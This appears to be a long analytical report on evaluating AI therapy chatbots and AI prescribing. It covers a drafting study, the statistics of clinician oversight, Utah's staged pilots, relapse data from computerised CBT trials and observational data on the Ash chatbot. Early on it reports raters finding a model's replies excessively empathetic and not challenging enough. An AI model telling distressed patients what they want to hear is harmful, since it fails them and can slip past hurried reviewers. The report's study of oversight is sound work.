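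The researchers wrote fictitious patient messages and had experienced therapists and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reply to them. Fifty-four clinicians rated replies to five of the messages without knowing who had written which. On a scale from 1 to 5, overall quality averaged 4.00 for the model and 3.96 for the therapists. The model scored higher on empathy (4.31 against 4.08) and slightly lower on helpfulness (3.85 against 3.93). Some raters commented that its replies were generic, excessively empathetic or not challenging enough.

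The therapists wrote in Danish and a translator put their replies into English, which may have made the replies less polished. Llama 3.1 is also well behind current models. The more serious limitation is that five drafts provide almost no evidence about rare mistakes. A model that wrote unsafe replies 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of writing five safe ones.

Lamm and colleagues propose that therapists review and edit drafts before sending them. Their study supports trying this, but it evaluated unedited drafts and no real patient received one, so it can't show how much the editing would contribute. A clinic using such drafts could find out by saving each one with the message the therapist sent and counting how often therapists sent the draft unchanged, improved the wording or removed something dangerous.

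A high rate of unchanged drafts could mean that the drafts were good or that therapists approved them out of habit. Therapists in the study took a median of 18 minutes to write a reply, and a clinic would adopt drafting largely to cut that time. A hurried reviewer would probably notice a wrong instruction about medication, but would find it much easier to approve a warm message that fails to challenge the patient, which is the weakness the raters noticed.

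### What the reviewers' interventions hide

Imagine a supervised trial of an AI therapist with 1,000 patients. Clinicians step in for 20 of them, and nobody comes to serious harm. The company then wants to know how many people the AI would have harmed without the clinicians. If the clinicians' presence made no difference to the other 980 patients, the answer is:

harm without clinicians = harm among the other 980 + q × 20

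Here q is the share of interventions that prevented a serious harm. None of the 980 people were harmed, so the answer depends entirely on q, which the trial didn't measure.

| Share of interventions that prevented serious harm (q) | People the AI would have harmed alone | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 2% |

The trial's results are consistent with both q = 0 and q = 1. If q is 0, the clinicians corrected only replies that would have done no serious harm, and the AI is as safe without them. If q is 1, the AI alone would have seriously harmed one patient in 50.

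Enrolling more patients would not solve this, because a larger trial only reduces the uncertainty due to chance. With 200 interventions among 10,000 patients, the number of serious harms without supervision could still be anywhere from 0 to 200, or 0% to 2%. If a trial of 1,000 supervised patients had no serious harm, the rule of three would put the rate under supervision below about 0.3%. The equivalent upper bound on the intervention rate is about 3%, so the worst case for unsupervised use is about ten times that for supervised use.

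The range can also be wrong because the clinicians may have affected the other 980 patients. Some patients may write more honestly, or keep going through a bad week, because they know a person is reading. At the FDA's November 2025 meeting, the researcher Patricia Arean said trial participants engage more when they have some human contact, according to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). Developers may also repair the software after an early intervention, which would protect later patients. In either case, the number harmed without clinicians could exceed 20.

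This calculation can still work when clinicians are inattentive. If a clinician misses a dangerous reply and the patient is fine, that patient has in effect received unsupervised care, so the result counts as evidence about it. But the calculation needs a complete record of harm, including harm to patients who left. The bigger risk of inattention is to patients. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA's advisers that people often ignore frequent alerts, and one adviser asked how to stop companies from using too few staff to meet a requirement for human oversight.

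### Data that would narrow the range

The easiest improvement is to log every intervention. The clinician would record what the AI wrote, whether the patient had already seen it, what the clinician did and how serious the danger seemed. If 12 of the 20 interventions corrected a wrong date or a clumsy phrase, the plausible number that prevented harm falls to between 0 and 8. Readers can't narrow the range this way if a company publishes only the total.

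The log is more useful if other clinicians later reread a sample of conversations in which nobody stepped in. They will find some bad replies that the original reviewers missed, and researchers can check what happened to those patients. If one in ten of those patients deteriorated because of the reply, then 10% is a rough estimate of q from real outcomes. The estimate is probably too low, because the replies that reviewers miss tend to be less obviously dangerous than the ones they catch.

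For the cases that reviewers did catch, a blinded panel can estimate the chance of serious harm if the AI had continued alone. The panel reads each conversation up to the intervention, without knowing that anyone stepped in. Conversations without an intervention are mixed in so that the panel can't assume every case was dangerous. If the estimates for the 20 patients add up to 3, the best guess is that the AI alone would have seriously harmed three of them.

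The Kenyan panel shows that researchers can collect expert judgements on a thousand cases, but judging advice is easier than predicting what a patient would have done next. Clinicians are poor at predicting suicide, and the two experts who rated TherapyGym's transcripts agreed only moderately on much simpler judgements. Researchers could test a panel on the conversations in which nobody intervened, because they know how those patients fared. If the panel predicts ten harms in those conversations and none occurred, its estimates for the other cases are probably too high as well.

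Delayed review lets researchers observe some of the outcomes they would otherwise have to guess. Clinicians read the conversations a day late, but an automatic alert still calls them immediately in an emergency. Therabot's staff already worked with a very short delay, checking messages in near real time after the software had sent them. Suppose that 15 of the 20 problems waited a day for correction and none of those patients was harmed, while the other five triggered an emergency alert. The range of possible harms from a one-day delay would then narrow from 0–20 to 0–5.

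A day's delay provides little evidence about an error that nobody ever corrects, so researchers would have to lengthen the delay to a week and then a month. The emergency cases, which matter most, would stay uncertain however long the delay, because it would be unethical not to intervene. Randomly assigning patients to supervised or unsupervised care would measure the difference more directly, but researchers would need a good reason to believe that unsupervised care was safe before starting the trial. The FDA's advisers wanted evaluation to proceed in this order, beginning with clinician oversight.

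### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is already reducing oversight in steps, though for prescriptions instead of therapy. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photos of their face and answer health questions, and the AI chooses from a list of preapproved treatments that go on the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

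- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- For 500 patients after that, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample of prescriptions each week.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins and that the system refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for medical harm.

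The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company ordinarily can't move to the next stage until its AI reaches a set rate of agreement with the clinicians checking it. The clearest published thresholds are for another company, Legion Health, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The office requires more than 98% agreement from physicians on Legion's first 250 decisions, which they check in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. Once the AI meets both thresholds, the review shrinks to monthly random samples.

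These thresholds are good at detecting frequent mistakes. To pass Legion's first stage, the AI can have at most four disagreements in 250 cases. An AI that physicians disagree with 3% of the time would pass by luck about one time in eight. But it would then be allowed at most nine disagreements in the next 1,000 cases, when about 30 would be expected, so it would almost certainly fail.

The table gives the chance that at least one case of a rare harm would occur during the reviewed stages, assuming that each patient or request carries the same risk, independent of the others.

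| True rate of a harm | Acne pilot, first 100 patients | Acne pilot, first 600 patients | Legion, first 1,250 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 45% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 6% | 12% |

A harm that affects one acne patient in 1,000 would probably not appear before the review shrinks to weekly samples. Sampling would then be slow to find it. Doctronic, another company with a pilot in Utah, plans to have physicians read 10% of cases in its second phase. At that rate, the same error would have to occur 29 times before physicians had a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

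For acne creams this may be a reasonable risk, since most mistakes are mild and reversible. Nolla reports that before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. At 96% agreement, physicians would disagree with about 20 of the 500 prescriptions in the second stage, after the patients had received them. Most of those patients would probably have a less suitable cream. The same rate of disagreement would be much more worrying for replies to people with depression.

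A high rate of agreement can also come from how a company counts it. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for common drugs, and physicians reviewed all its decisions in the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. When the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, the second review could only raise the figure. Neither rate would meet Legion's first threshold, although some of the AI's errors were on the safe side, since physicians considered 31% of its referrals to a human overcautious.

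Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the state has started an independent review. To address the lack of a benchmark, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sensibly expects companies to publish how often the AI disagrees with reviewers alongside how often human reviewers disagree with each other (*Regulatory Relief Process*). If two physicians disagree about 9% of renewals, an AI that disagrees with them 9% of the time is doing quite well.

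The state cannot detect problems that both the AI and the physician miss by measuring how often they agree. The reviewing physician mostly sees what the AI collected. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice a patient getting worse, and neither the AI nor a reviewer reading its summary will notice a symptom that nobody asked about. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to Doctronic's pilot in April and called for its suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, complains that designs like these replace continuous human review with occasional review.

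Therapy would be much harder to supervise this way. An acne prescription is one decision from a short list, and a physician can check it in minutes. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages, so at that rate 600 therapy patients would send about 156,000, each with a reply that could be slightly wrong. The state would have to decide whether one bad sentence, one bad session or a bad course of treatment counts as a disagreement. It would also need to wait longer, because dependence on a chatbot or a slowly growing delusion might not show until long after a patient had passed through the reviewed stages.

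### The comparison with trainee therapists

Human therapists also gain independence in steps. In the United States they typically need a graduate degree, a licensing exam and often a few thousand hours of supervised practice. Supervisors rarely watch every session, so they rely on recordings, notes and what the trainee tells them. They don't usually require proof that the trainee's patients stay well for a year. Arean suggested to the FDA's advisers that clinician credentialing could be a model for chatbots, with reviews of transcripts or simulated sessions and continued monitoring afterwards.

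Developers can fairly complain that chatbots are held to a stricter standard than trainees. If either treats 100 patients without serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is about 3%, yet we let the trainee practise alone. Nicholas Jacobson similarly argued at the FDA's meeting that human performance should set the standard, as it does for self-driving cars. A chatbot's record is also more complete than a trainee's, because the software can store every conversation for review.

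The main difference between a therapist and a chatbot is how many people one mistake can reach. A therapist with a blind spot that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would harm about one person every 20 years if they saw 50 new patients a year. A chatbot with the same blind spot and a million users would harm about 1,000 people, possibly within months, and more likely than not, none of the first 600 patients would have been harmed. Evidence that is enough for one therapist is therefore too weak for a product with a million users, even if the two are equally skilled.

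A supervisor can also assume more about a trainee than about a chatbot with the same record. A person who handles 100 patients sensibly will probably handle the next one sensibly, and will usually realise when a case is beyond them and ask for help. A language model can do well with 100 patients and then respond badly to an unusual phrase. Doctronic's agreement with Utah now partly accounts for this by requiring the AI to pass 250 supervised prescriptions in each group of drugs before it can advance with that group. An AI therapist that had earned independence with mild depression would similarly have to earn it again for panic disorder, and probably also after a major change to the underlying model, which has no real equivalent in a human career.

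## Studies that follow patients for months or years

No published trial of generative AI therapy seems to have measured patients six months or more after treatment ended. The Kai trial came closest, with a survey three months after a 12-week course, while the Therabot results that Dartmouth announced stop at week eight. The long-term evidence comes from studies of therapy with humans and of older computer programs that take users through fixed CBT lessons. Some of these studies followed patients for two years or more. Several found that the gap between treated patients and a comparison group narrowed within a year, and that many people who had recovered became ill again.

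### A two-year trial in British general practice

*Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) describes the REEACT trial, which compared two such programs with ordinary care. Beating the Blues was a commercial product with eight sessions of about 50 minutes. MoodGYM, from the Australian National University, was free and had five weekly modules and a revision week. Both had reduced depression in trials led by their developers, and national treatment guidelines endorsed both.

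The researchers recruited 691 adults with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more through 83 general practices. They randomly assigned 239 to usual care from their general practitioner (GP) and offered the others the same care plus one of the two programs, with weekly phone calls to encourage them and fix technical problems. Usual care could include antidepressants or counselling. The table shows the share of respondents in each group who still scored 10 or more.

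| Group | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the Blues | 50% | 35% | 42% |
| MoodGYM | 49% | 30% | 34% |
| Usual GP care alone | 44% | 40% | 39% |

Gilbody and colleagues chose four months in advance as the main test of the two programs, and at that point neither did better than usual care. At 12 months the odds of still being depressed were 44% lower with MoodGYM than with usual care, but by 24 months the difference was no longer significant. A trial that measured only at 12 months would have made MoodGYM look like a success. Testing two programs at three time points makes six comparisons, which, if independent, would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. The researchers found the 12-month result difficult to interpret, and it may well have been due to chance.

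Patients completed a median of two of the eight Beating the Blues sessions and one of the six MoodGYM sessions, despite the phone calls. Knowles, Lovell and colleagues (2015) interviewed 36 of the trial's patients for *Patient experience of computerised therapy for depression in primary care*. Some could not accept therapy without human contact, while others liked the anonymity and flexibility. Gilbody and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to low use, not to the content of the lessons. That is plausible, but a doctor who offers the program gets the same result either way. Another possible reason for the poor result is that 19% of the usual-care group also reported using computerised CBT, which would have made the groups more alike.

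The REEACT trial is a reason to be cautious about the chatbot studies, because developers were involved in most of those too. Therabot's users spent far longer with the app than most REEACT patients spent on their lessons, but they had volunteered through an advertisement, and patients whose doctor suggests a chatbot may be less keen to use it.

REEACT also shows how many serious events to expect in a long trial of depressed adults. Thirty-nine patients (6%) had at least one, usually a hospital admission, and two patients died. The rate was 6% with usual care alone, 7% with Beating the Blues and 4% with MoodGYM. Reviewers judged 48 of the 49 events unrelated or unlikely to be related to the programs, and lacked the information to judge the other.

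REEACT followed its patients for roughly 1,000 person-years after allowing for dropout, compared with about 136 in the five chatbot treatment trials combined. A third of the patients did not respond at 24 months. The trial took more than six years, from the first enrolment in August 2009 through the last follow-up in April 2013 to publication in November 2015.

### How long the benefit of human guidance lasts

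Some internet CBT programs include a human guide, who might comment on exercises or answer questions about the lessons. Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues pooled the individual records of 8,107 people from 36 trials to compare guided and unguided programs (*Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, 2021). They counted a program as guided only if the human support concerned the therapy itself. REEACT's phone calls did not, so its two programs count as unguided.

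Each figure in the table is how many points lower the average PHQ-9 score was with the first treatment named. A minus sign means the score was higher. Both studies counted months from the start of the trial.

| Comparison | After treatment | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided program, against usual care | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | No data |
| Unguided program, against usual care | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | No data |
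| Guided program, against unguided | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | No data |
| MoodGYM in REEACT, against usual care | −0.1 (month 4) | No data | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Beating the Blues in REEACT, against usual care | −0.7 (month 4) | No data | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Guidance helped at the end of treatment, when 48% of people in guided programs had at least halved their symptoms, compared with 37% in unguided ones. By six months the difference in scores had almost disappeared. At 12 months the confidence interval for the effect of guidance ran from 0.4 points better to 0.5 points worse, so any average benefit was probably too small for patients to notice.

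The guided group lost most of its lead over usual care, while the unguided group's smaller lead shrank less. Guided patients may have recovered sooner and the others caught up later, or some guided patients may have got worse once the guide stopped writing. Average scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Only eight trials had data at six months and eight at 12, so the later columns describe a different set of patients from the first. But the result was similar in a single trial that measured the same patients twice. According to *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services*, Gilbody's group found that guidance reduced depression at four months but not at 12.

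Some of the best evidence for unsupervised use is that patients treated without a human involved scored less than one PHQ-9 point worse on average, and the difference did not last. A three-month trial of supervised against unsupervised AI therapy could therefore be misleading, because the supervised version could do better at three months and be no better at a year.

However, the benefit of guidance differs greatly by severity. Karyotaki and colleagues used their model to predict results for hypothetical patients. For an unemployed 35-year-old woman with a PHQ-9 score of 25, the predicted benefit of guidance after treatment was 2.2 points. For an employed 55-year-old man with a score of 10, it was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This result fits the FDA advisers' greater comfort with mild symptoms.

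The finding is also much stronger evidence about effectiveness than about safety. A fixed program shows everyone the same lessons, and its developers can check every sentence in advance, so the guide provides encouragement and explanation but isn't needed to catch dangerous sentences. A clinician who reviews a chatbot's conversations does both, and these trials measured only the effect of removing encouragement and explanation.

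### How well face-to-face therapy lasts

The CoBalT trial followed patients for longer. It originally enrolled 469 people whose depression had not responded to antidepressants, some of whom received CBT as well as their usual care. *Long-term effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of cognitive behavioural therapy* (Wiles, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) reports the later follow-up. The trial measured depression with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, where higher scores are worse.

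*Mechanisms Matter* reports that depression scores at 12 months averaged 17.0 in the CBT group and 21.7 in the usual-care group. Three to five years after the trial began, the averages were 19.2 and 23.4. Both groups had become slightly more depressed, and the gap between them had narrowed slightly, from 4.7 points to 4.2. *Sensitivity to missing not at random dropout in clinical trials*, which reanalysed the trial, gives an adjusted difference of 3.6 points at an average of 46 months, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 6.6.

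CBT still showed a benefit years after the therapy had ended, which is remarkable, but 47% of the patients were missing by then. If CBT made no lasting difference to the missing patients, the average benefit across all patients would be about half as large, at roughly 1.9 points. The patients who saw a human therapist were also harder to treat than those in the internet programs, so the comparison doesn't prove that a human therapist's effects last longer than a computer's.

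Newer reviews support the view that therapy has lasting effects. PsyPost's *Talk therapy provides enduring relief from depression years after treatment* reports on a June 2026 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many trials, by Pim Cuijpers of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and his colleagues. Earlier reviews had grouped follow-ups into broad categories, but this one charted the effect of therapy as a continuous curve over time and found that the benefits last for several years. *Long‐Term Psychodynamic Psychotherapy for Depression*, a September 2026 review of a longer, more exploratory talking therapy, found a small effect of 0.28 across all time points. The benefit was still present at 12 to 18 months, but only seven of the 16 trials reported any follow-up.

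The newer evidence on digital treatment covers shorter periods. *Effectiveness of Digital Behavioral Activation Interventions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025) pooled trials of programs that help people return to rewarding activities. It found lower depression scores than in the control groups at two, three and six months. A September 2026 review, *Efficacy of prescription-eligible digital health applications for depression and generalized anxiety disorder*, covered apps that German doctors can prescribe. It found an effect of 0.35 at six months, which is fairly good for software. But all four trials behind that figure tested the same program, Deprexis, and two of them had a disproportionate influence on the result.

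The reviewers could use follow-up data from only four of the nine studies in the German review that had any. The other five reported results only for people who had completed the program, only for the treated group, or only as changes within each group. Chatbot trials could easily repeat these mistakes. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy on Major Depressive Disorder* (2026), a Chinese trial, followed the treated patients for 12 months. But as in the Therabot trial, the waitlist group received the treatment after eight weeks, so there was no untreated group to compare with after that.

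### When people relapse

Most trials measure patients two or three times after treatment, so they can't show exactly when relapses happen. *How durable is the effect of low intensity CBT* (Ali, Rhodes and colleagues, 2017) instead tracked symptoms every month in 439 patients who had recovered after low-intensity CBT in an English NHS service. In this treatment, which usually lasts fewer than eight sessions, trained coaches help people work through self-help material in person, by phone or online. The researchers recorded a relapse when a patient's depression or anxiety score rose by at least 5 points and crossed the cut-off for a clinical problem.

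Within a year of low-intensity CBT, 53% of patients had relapsed. *Relapse and recurrence of common mental health problems after low intensity CBT* (Delgadillo, Rhodes and colleagues, 2018) followed them for a second year, by the end of which 66% had relapsed. The last column below, calculated from these results, shows the chance that someone who was still well would relapse in the next month.

| Months after treatment | Relapsed by the end of the period | Monthly risk for people still well |
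|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 26% | 14% |
| 2–4 | 37% | 8% |
| 4–6 | 42% | 4% |
| 6–12 | 53% | 3% |
| 12–18 | 59% | 2% |
| 18–24 | 66% | 3% |

The risk falls steeply for about four months and then settles at 2% to 4% a month. This pattern is a much better basis for choosing follow-up dates than round numbers are. For depression, it suggests the following:

- **Two and four months after treatment.** These points cover the period of highest risk. More than half of the relapses seen in two years happened by month four.
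- **Six months.** By this point the steep phase is over, and the trial has caught about 63% of the two-year total.
- **Twelve months.** This catches about 80% and shows whether the slower relapses differ between groups.
- **Twenty-four months.** The remaining 20% appear here, along with any relapses that a treatment delayed but did not prevent.

The Kai follow-up took place three months after treatment, when relapses are still accumulating quickly and roughly half of the two-year total would have occurred. For ordinary CBT, the second year adds less information because relapse is fairly predictable by then. If the monthly risk between months six and 12 had simply continued, 69% of people would have relapsed by month 24, close to the observed 66%. A trial of a brief, finished treatment could therefore reasonably stop at 12 months, assuming that nothing important about the treatment changes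 in the second year.

The exact percentages are less certain than the shape of the curve. Only 439 of about 2,100 eligible patients took part, all from one service. They had slightly milder depression at the end of treatment than those who didn't take part, and some people who stopped answering had probably relapsed. Both suggest that the true relapse rate is higher. By month 24 only 34 people were still well and under observation, so the last row of the table is the least certain.

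Comparing relapse rates between studies also requires care, because measuring patients more often detects more relapses. In the online CBT study by Palacios and colleagues, 29% of recovered patients relapsed over nine months, compared with about 47% at the same point in the study that measured patients monthly. Palacios and colleagues measured only every three months and counted a relapse only if scores rose by at least 6 points. The patients may also have differed, but a company that measured its users twice a year could report a relapse rate far below the published ones without having a better product.

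Patients who finished treatment with mild remaining symptoms, a PHQ-9 score of 5 to 9, were almost twice as likely to relapse as those who scored 4 or below, which is a good reason to report remission as well as recovery. But part of the difference follows from the definition of relapse, because a patient who finished at 5 needed to rise by only 5 points to count as a relapse, while one who finished at 1 needed to rise by 9.

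Delgadillo and colleagues contrast their 66% relapse rate with rates of about 30% after full courses of CBT, and suggest that halving the length of treatment may halve how long its effects last. The comparison is probably too harsh. *Long-term outcomes at 24- and 36-month follow-up in the intervention arm*, a Norwegian study, reports that earlier research found relapse rates after CBT for depression of about 29% in the first year but 54% by the second. Low-intensity CBT looks less durable at 12 months, but the gap is much smaller by two years. The gap is still relevant to chatbots, which resemble brief self-help more than a full course with a therapist.

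### Anxiety can follow a different course

The follow-up schedule for depression doesn't suit every condition, because some keep improving after treatment. *Long-term outcomes of internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for paediatric anxiety disorders* followed 73 young people who had recovered from an anxiety disorder after internet CBT. Their average severity rating (higher is worse) fell from 4.4 before treatment to 2.9 at the end, 2.2 three months later and 1.7 at 12 months. More than a quarter of the total improvement came in the three months after treatment stopped. A plausible reason is that CBT for anxiety teaches people to face what they fear, and they keep practising in daily life after treatment ends.

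For a condition like this, the end of treatment is too early to judge the benefit and could make a treatment look weaker than it is. Three months later would be a better time for the main measurement, with another at 12 months to check that the gain has lasted. Researchers would have less need for monthly measurements in the first few months, since the main question is how far people go on improving.

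The 73 young people are a favourable sample, because the figures leave out everyone who did not recover, and some of the 73 would have improved with age anyway. Adults may also do worse. Ali and colleagues cite relapse rates of 39% to 56% after treatment for anxiety disorders, so a trial in adults still needs a plan for finding relapses. Some longer-term evidence is encouraging. *Digital Health Intervention for and Long-Term Health Outcomes of a Divorce Cohort* cites a study in which improvements from internet CBT for social anxiety lasted five years, although the patients reported their own symptoms and those who answered were not a random sample.

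A trial that enrolled some people with depression and others with anxiety, as the Therabot trial did, would need a follow-up schedule for each condition. If it averaged all patients' scores at a single date, relapses among the depressed patients could cancel out continued gains among the anxious ones.

### What transfers to AI therapy

Findings about the natural course of depression are the safest to apply to AI therapy. Depression often comes back after treatment. Ali and colleagues cite estimates that about 50% of people have another episode after their first, 70% after their second and 90% after their third. People in comparison groups also keep improving for months, as REEACT's usual-care group did. Both facts hold whether the treatment came from a person, a fixed program or a language model.

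The timing of relapse may not transfer as well to chatbots, because it depends on treatment ending. Coaches stop after seven sessions, and the risk is highest in the weeks that follow. A chatbot can still be available then, and it could ask about symptoms every fortnight and, if the score rises, go back over the exercises that helped before. Ali and colleagues recommend similar support from humans, with occasional booster sessions and a case manager in the first four to six months, but few services can afford this for every patient.

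Human therapists can help prevent relapse. *The effect of CBT and its modifications for relapse prevention* describes a trial in which preventive CBT reduced the risk of relapse at any given time by 29% over five and a half years. The reduction was 54% among people with four or more previous episodes, but only 14%, which was not statistically significant, among those with fewer. An AI therapy trial should therefore record how many episodes each person has had, because a product tested mostly on people in their first episode might seem not to prevent relapse even if it could help those at higher risk.

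Making a program available is not enough if patients don't return to it. Half of the patients offered MoodGYM, which was free and online, completed no more than one session. Chatbots may keep more patients because they are easier to use and reply to what people type. But someone who is relapsing may be losing interest in everything, including the app. Before a company claims that its product prevents relapse, it should be able to show how many of the users whose symptoms returned were still using it at the time.

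Continued access also changes what a 12-month score means. After a course of CBT, a good score a year later suggests that the patient learned something that lasted. If the patient still uses the chatbot every day, the same score may be closer to that of someone still taking an antidepressant, and the improvement may not last if the company raises its price or shuts down. Relapse rates after people stop medication are upwards of 50%, according to Delgadillo and colleagues. The divorce study mentions an app for heart patients whose benefits had faded by the fifth year, once structured support ended. AI therapy could have lasting effects or work only while patients use it, and only measurements taken after access ends would show which.

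When treatment has no fixed end, researchers also need another point from which to measure follow-up. They could compare the groups at fixed times from the start of the trial, which treats everyone alike, and separately count the months from when each person first recovers. The second measure is needed because a chatbot user who recovers in week six reaches the period of highest relapse risk earlier than one who recovers in month five. Monthly questionnaires would supply data for both measures, and software can send them at almost no cost.

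The older studies offer almost no guidance on harms that could build up with long use. Patients could not become attached to REEACT's fixed lessons as people do to chatbots, and the lessons contained no replies that could affirm a patient's delusion. Relapse in the second year after brief CBT looked much like relapse at the end of the first, but there are no such data on dependence on an AI. The case for measuring at 24 months is therefore stronger for a chatbot that patients keep using than for a course that ends.

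## Records from AI systems already in public use

Records from public use can reveal harms that are too rare or too slow for a trial to catch. The five chatbot treatment trials add up to about 136 person-years of observation, a total that a product with 100,000 regular users passes in about 12 hours. Its users also include people the trials excluded, and some will keep using it for years. These records are much less useful for showing what caused an improvement or a harm, because users were not randomly assigned to the product.

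People who turn to chatbots for help differ from those who don't. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support or other help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe distress. Comparing the two groups could make a harmless chatbot look harmful, because the people who sought help were in worse health to begin with. Comparing their scores with their own earlier scores can instead make a useless chatbot look helpful.

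### Ten weeks with Ash

*Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the second kind of comparison. The researchers studied Ash, a therapy chatbot that anyone in the United States could download. Hull and Zhang work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the data came from the company's own quality checks. The other two researchers are at universities, and one of them, Patricia Arean, spoke at the FDA's November 2025 meeting.

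Users came through advertisements on Meta's platforms between May and September 2025. They completed surveys at the start and after two, four, six and ten weeks. The study had no comparison group. The researchers kept 305 of the 1,808 user records they reviewed. They included people who scored at least 10 for depression or anxiety at the start and answered at least one later survey, and excluded those with a psychotic disorder or active suicidal thoughts. Of the 305, only 160 (52%) completed every survey.

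| Average | Start | Week 6 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 15.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 13.1 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Loneliness (higher is lonelier) | 12.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Times a week spent with someone from another household | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Users in this study spent more time with other people, the opposite of what critics of chatbots fear. Few chatbot studies measure this. Not all users improved, and the researchers' statistical model put 48% of users in a group whose scores hardly changed.

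Ash's software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions (1%) as a possible crisis, and a clinician reviewed each one. The researchers also checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions for missed crises and found none. By the rule of three, up to 0.25% of all sessions, or about 19, could still have contained one. If all 76 flags were real, the software may have missed between none and a fifth of all crises.

Hull and colleagues point out that the effect size for depression, 0.93, is larger than the 0.61 that a pooled analysis found for psychotherapy. But the 0.93, like Therabot's 51%, compares users with their own starting scores, while the 0.61 compares treated people with a control group. In the Therabot trial, the waitlist group's average fell by 4.22 points with a standard deviation of about 6. Measured against starting scores, that is an effect size of 0.7, which is also larger than 0.61.

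### How a useless app can look effective

People tend to start using an app when they feel worst. Suppose that the average PHQ-9 score among the people who might use an app is 10, and that a newcomer scores 15. If the correlation between a person's scores two months apart is 0.6, the newcomer's expected score two months later is:

10 + 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 13

On average, the newcomer will keep only 60% of the 5-point gap, so the score will fall by 2 points without treatment. The earlier Therabot example of regression to the mean used 0.84 because it covered only measurement error. Over two months, depression also comes and goes, which lowers the correlation and makes the expected fall larger. The formula is also meant for a 15 recorded on an ordinary day. If someone downloads an app during their worst week of the year, their score will probably fall further.

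Missing surveys can also make an app look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 new users try an app that does nothing. After two months, half have improved and half are slightly worse. If those who feel better are twice as likely to answer the survey, about two-thirds of the responses will come from people who improved.

| Group | People | Average score at two months | People who answer |
|---|---|---|---|
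| Improved | 500 | 10 | 300 |
| Slightly worse | 500 | 16 | 150 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 13 | 450 |

The 450 people who answer have an average score of 12, so the company sees a fall of 3 points. With a standard deviation of 5, that is an effect size of 0.6, even though the app does nothing. A third of the people who answer got worse, compared with half of all users.

Hull and colleagues found that users who stopped answering had last recorded scores similar to those of users who continued, which is somewhat reassuring. But those scores were recorded before the users left, so they can't show what happened afterwards. The comparison also covered only the 305 people who had answered at least one follow-up survey.

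The closest thing to a comparison group for Ash is probably the Therabot waitlist, whose members also answered advertisements on Meta's platforms and started at about 15.5. Their average score fell by 4.22 points in eight weeks, while the average for Ash's users fell by 5.3 points in ten. By this rough comparison, about 80% of the improvement could have happened without Ash. The remaining point could be due to Ash, the extra two weeks, missing surveys, differences between the two groups or other treatment. Among Ash's users, 24% were in psychotherapy and 36% were taking psychiatric medication.

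Hull and colleagues acknowledge that natural recovery or a placebo effect could explain the results, so the causal claim in their title goes too far. They argue that their users improved more than published control groups, which they say improved by 16% on average. But the Therabot waitlist group improved by about 27%, so their argument depends heavily on the choice of control group.

The researchers also report that people who used Ash more improved more. Across all 305 users, only one of the six links tested, between days of use and depression, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The links were clearer once the researchers had divided users into improvers and non-responders, but this is partly circular because they used the depression scores to sort users. Among the non-responders, heavier use went with slightly worse results.

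### Who is still there after a month

Of the 305 Ash users, 97% had at least one session in the first two weeks, 84% in weeks three and four, 71% in weeks five and six, and 43% in weeks seven to ten. Average time with the chatbot fell from 248 minutes in the first two weeks to 57 minutes in the last four. Only 22% of those who stopped before week six had already improved.

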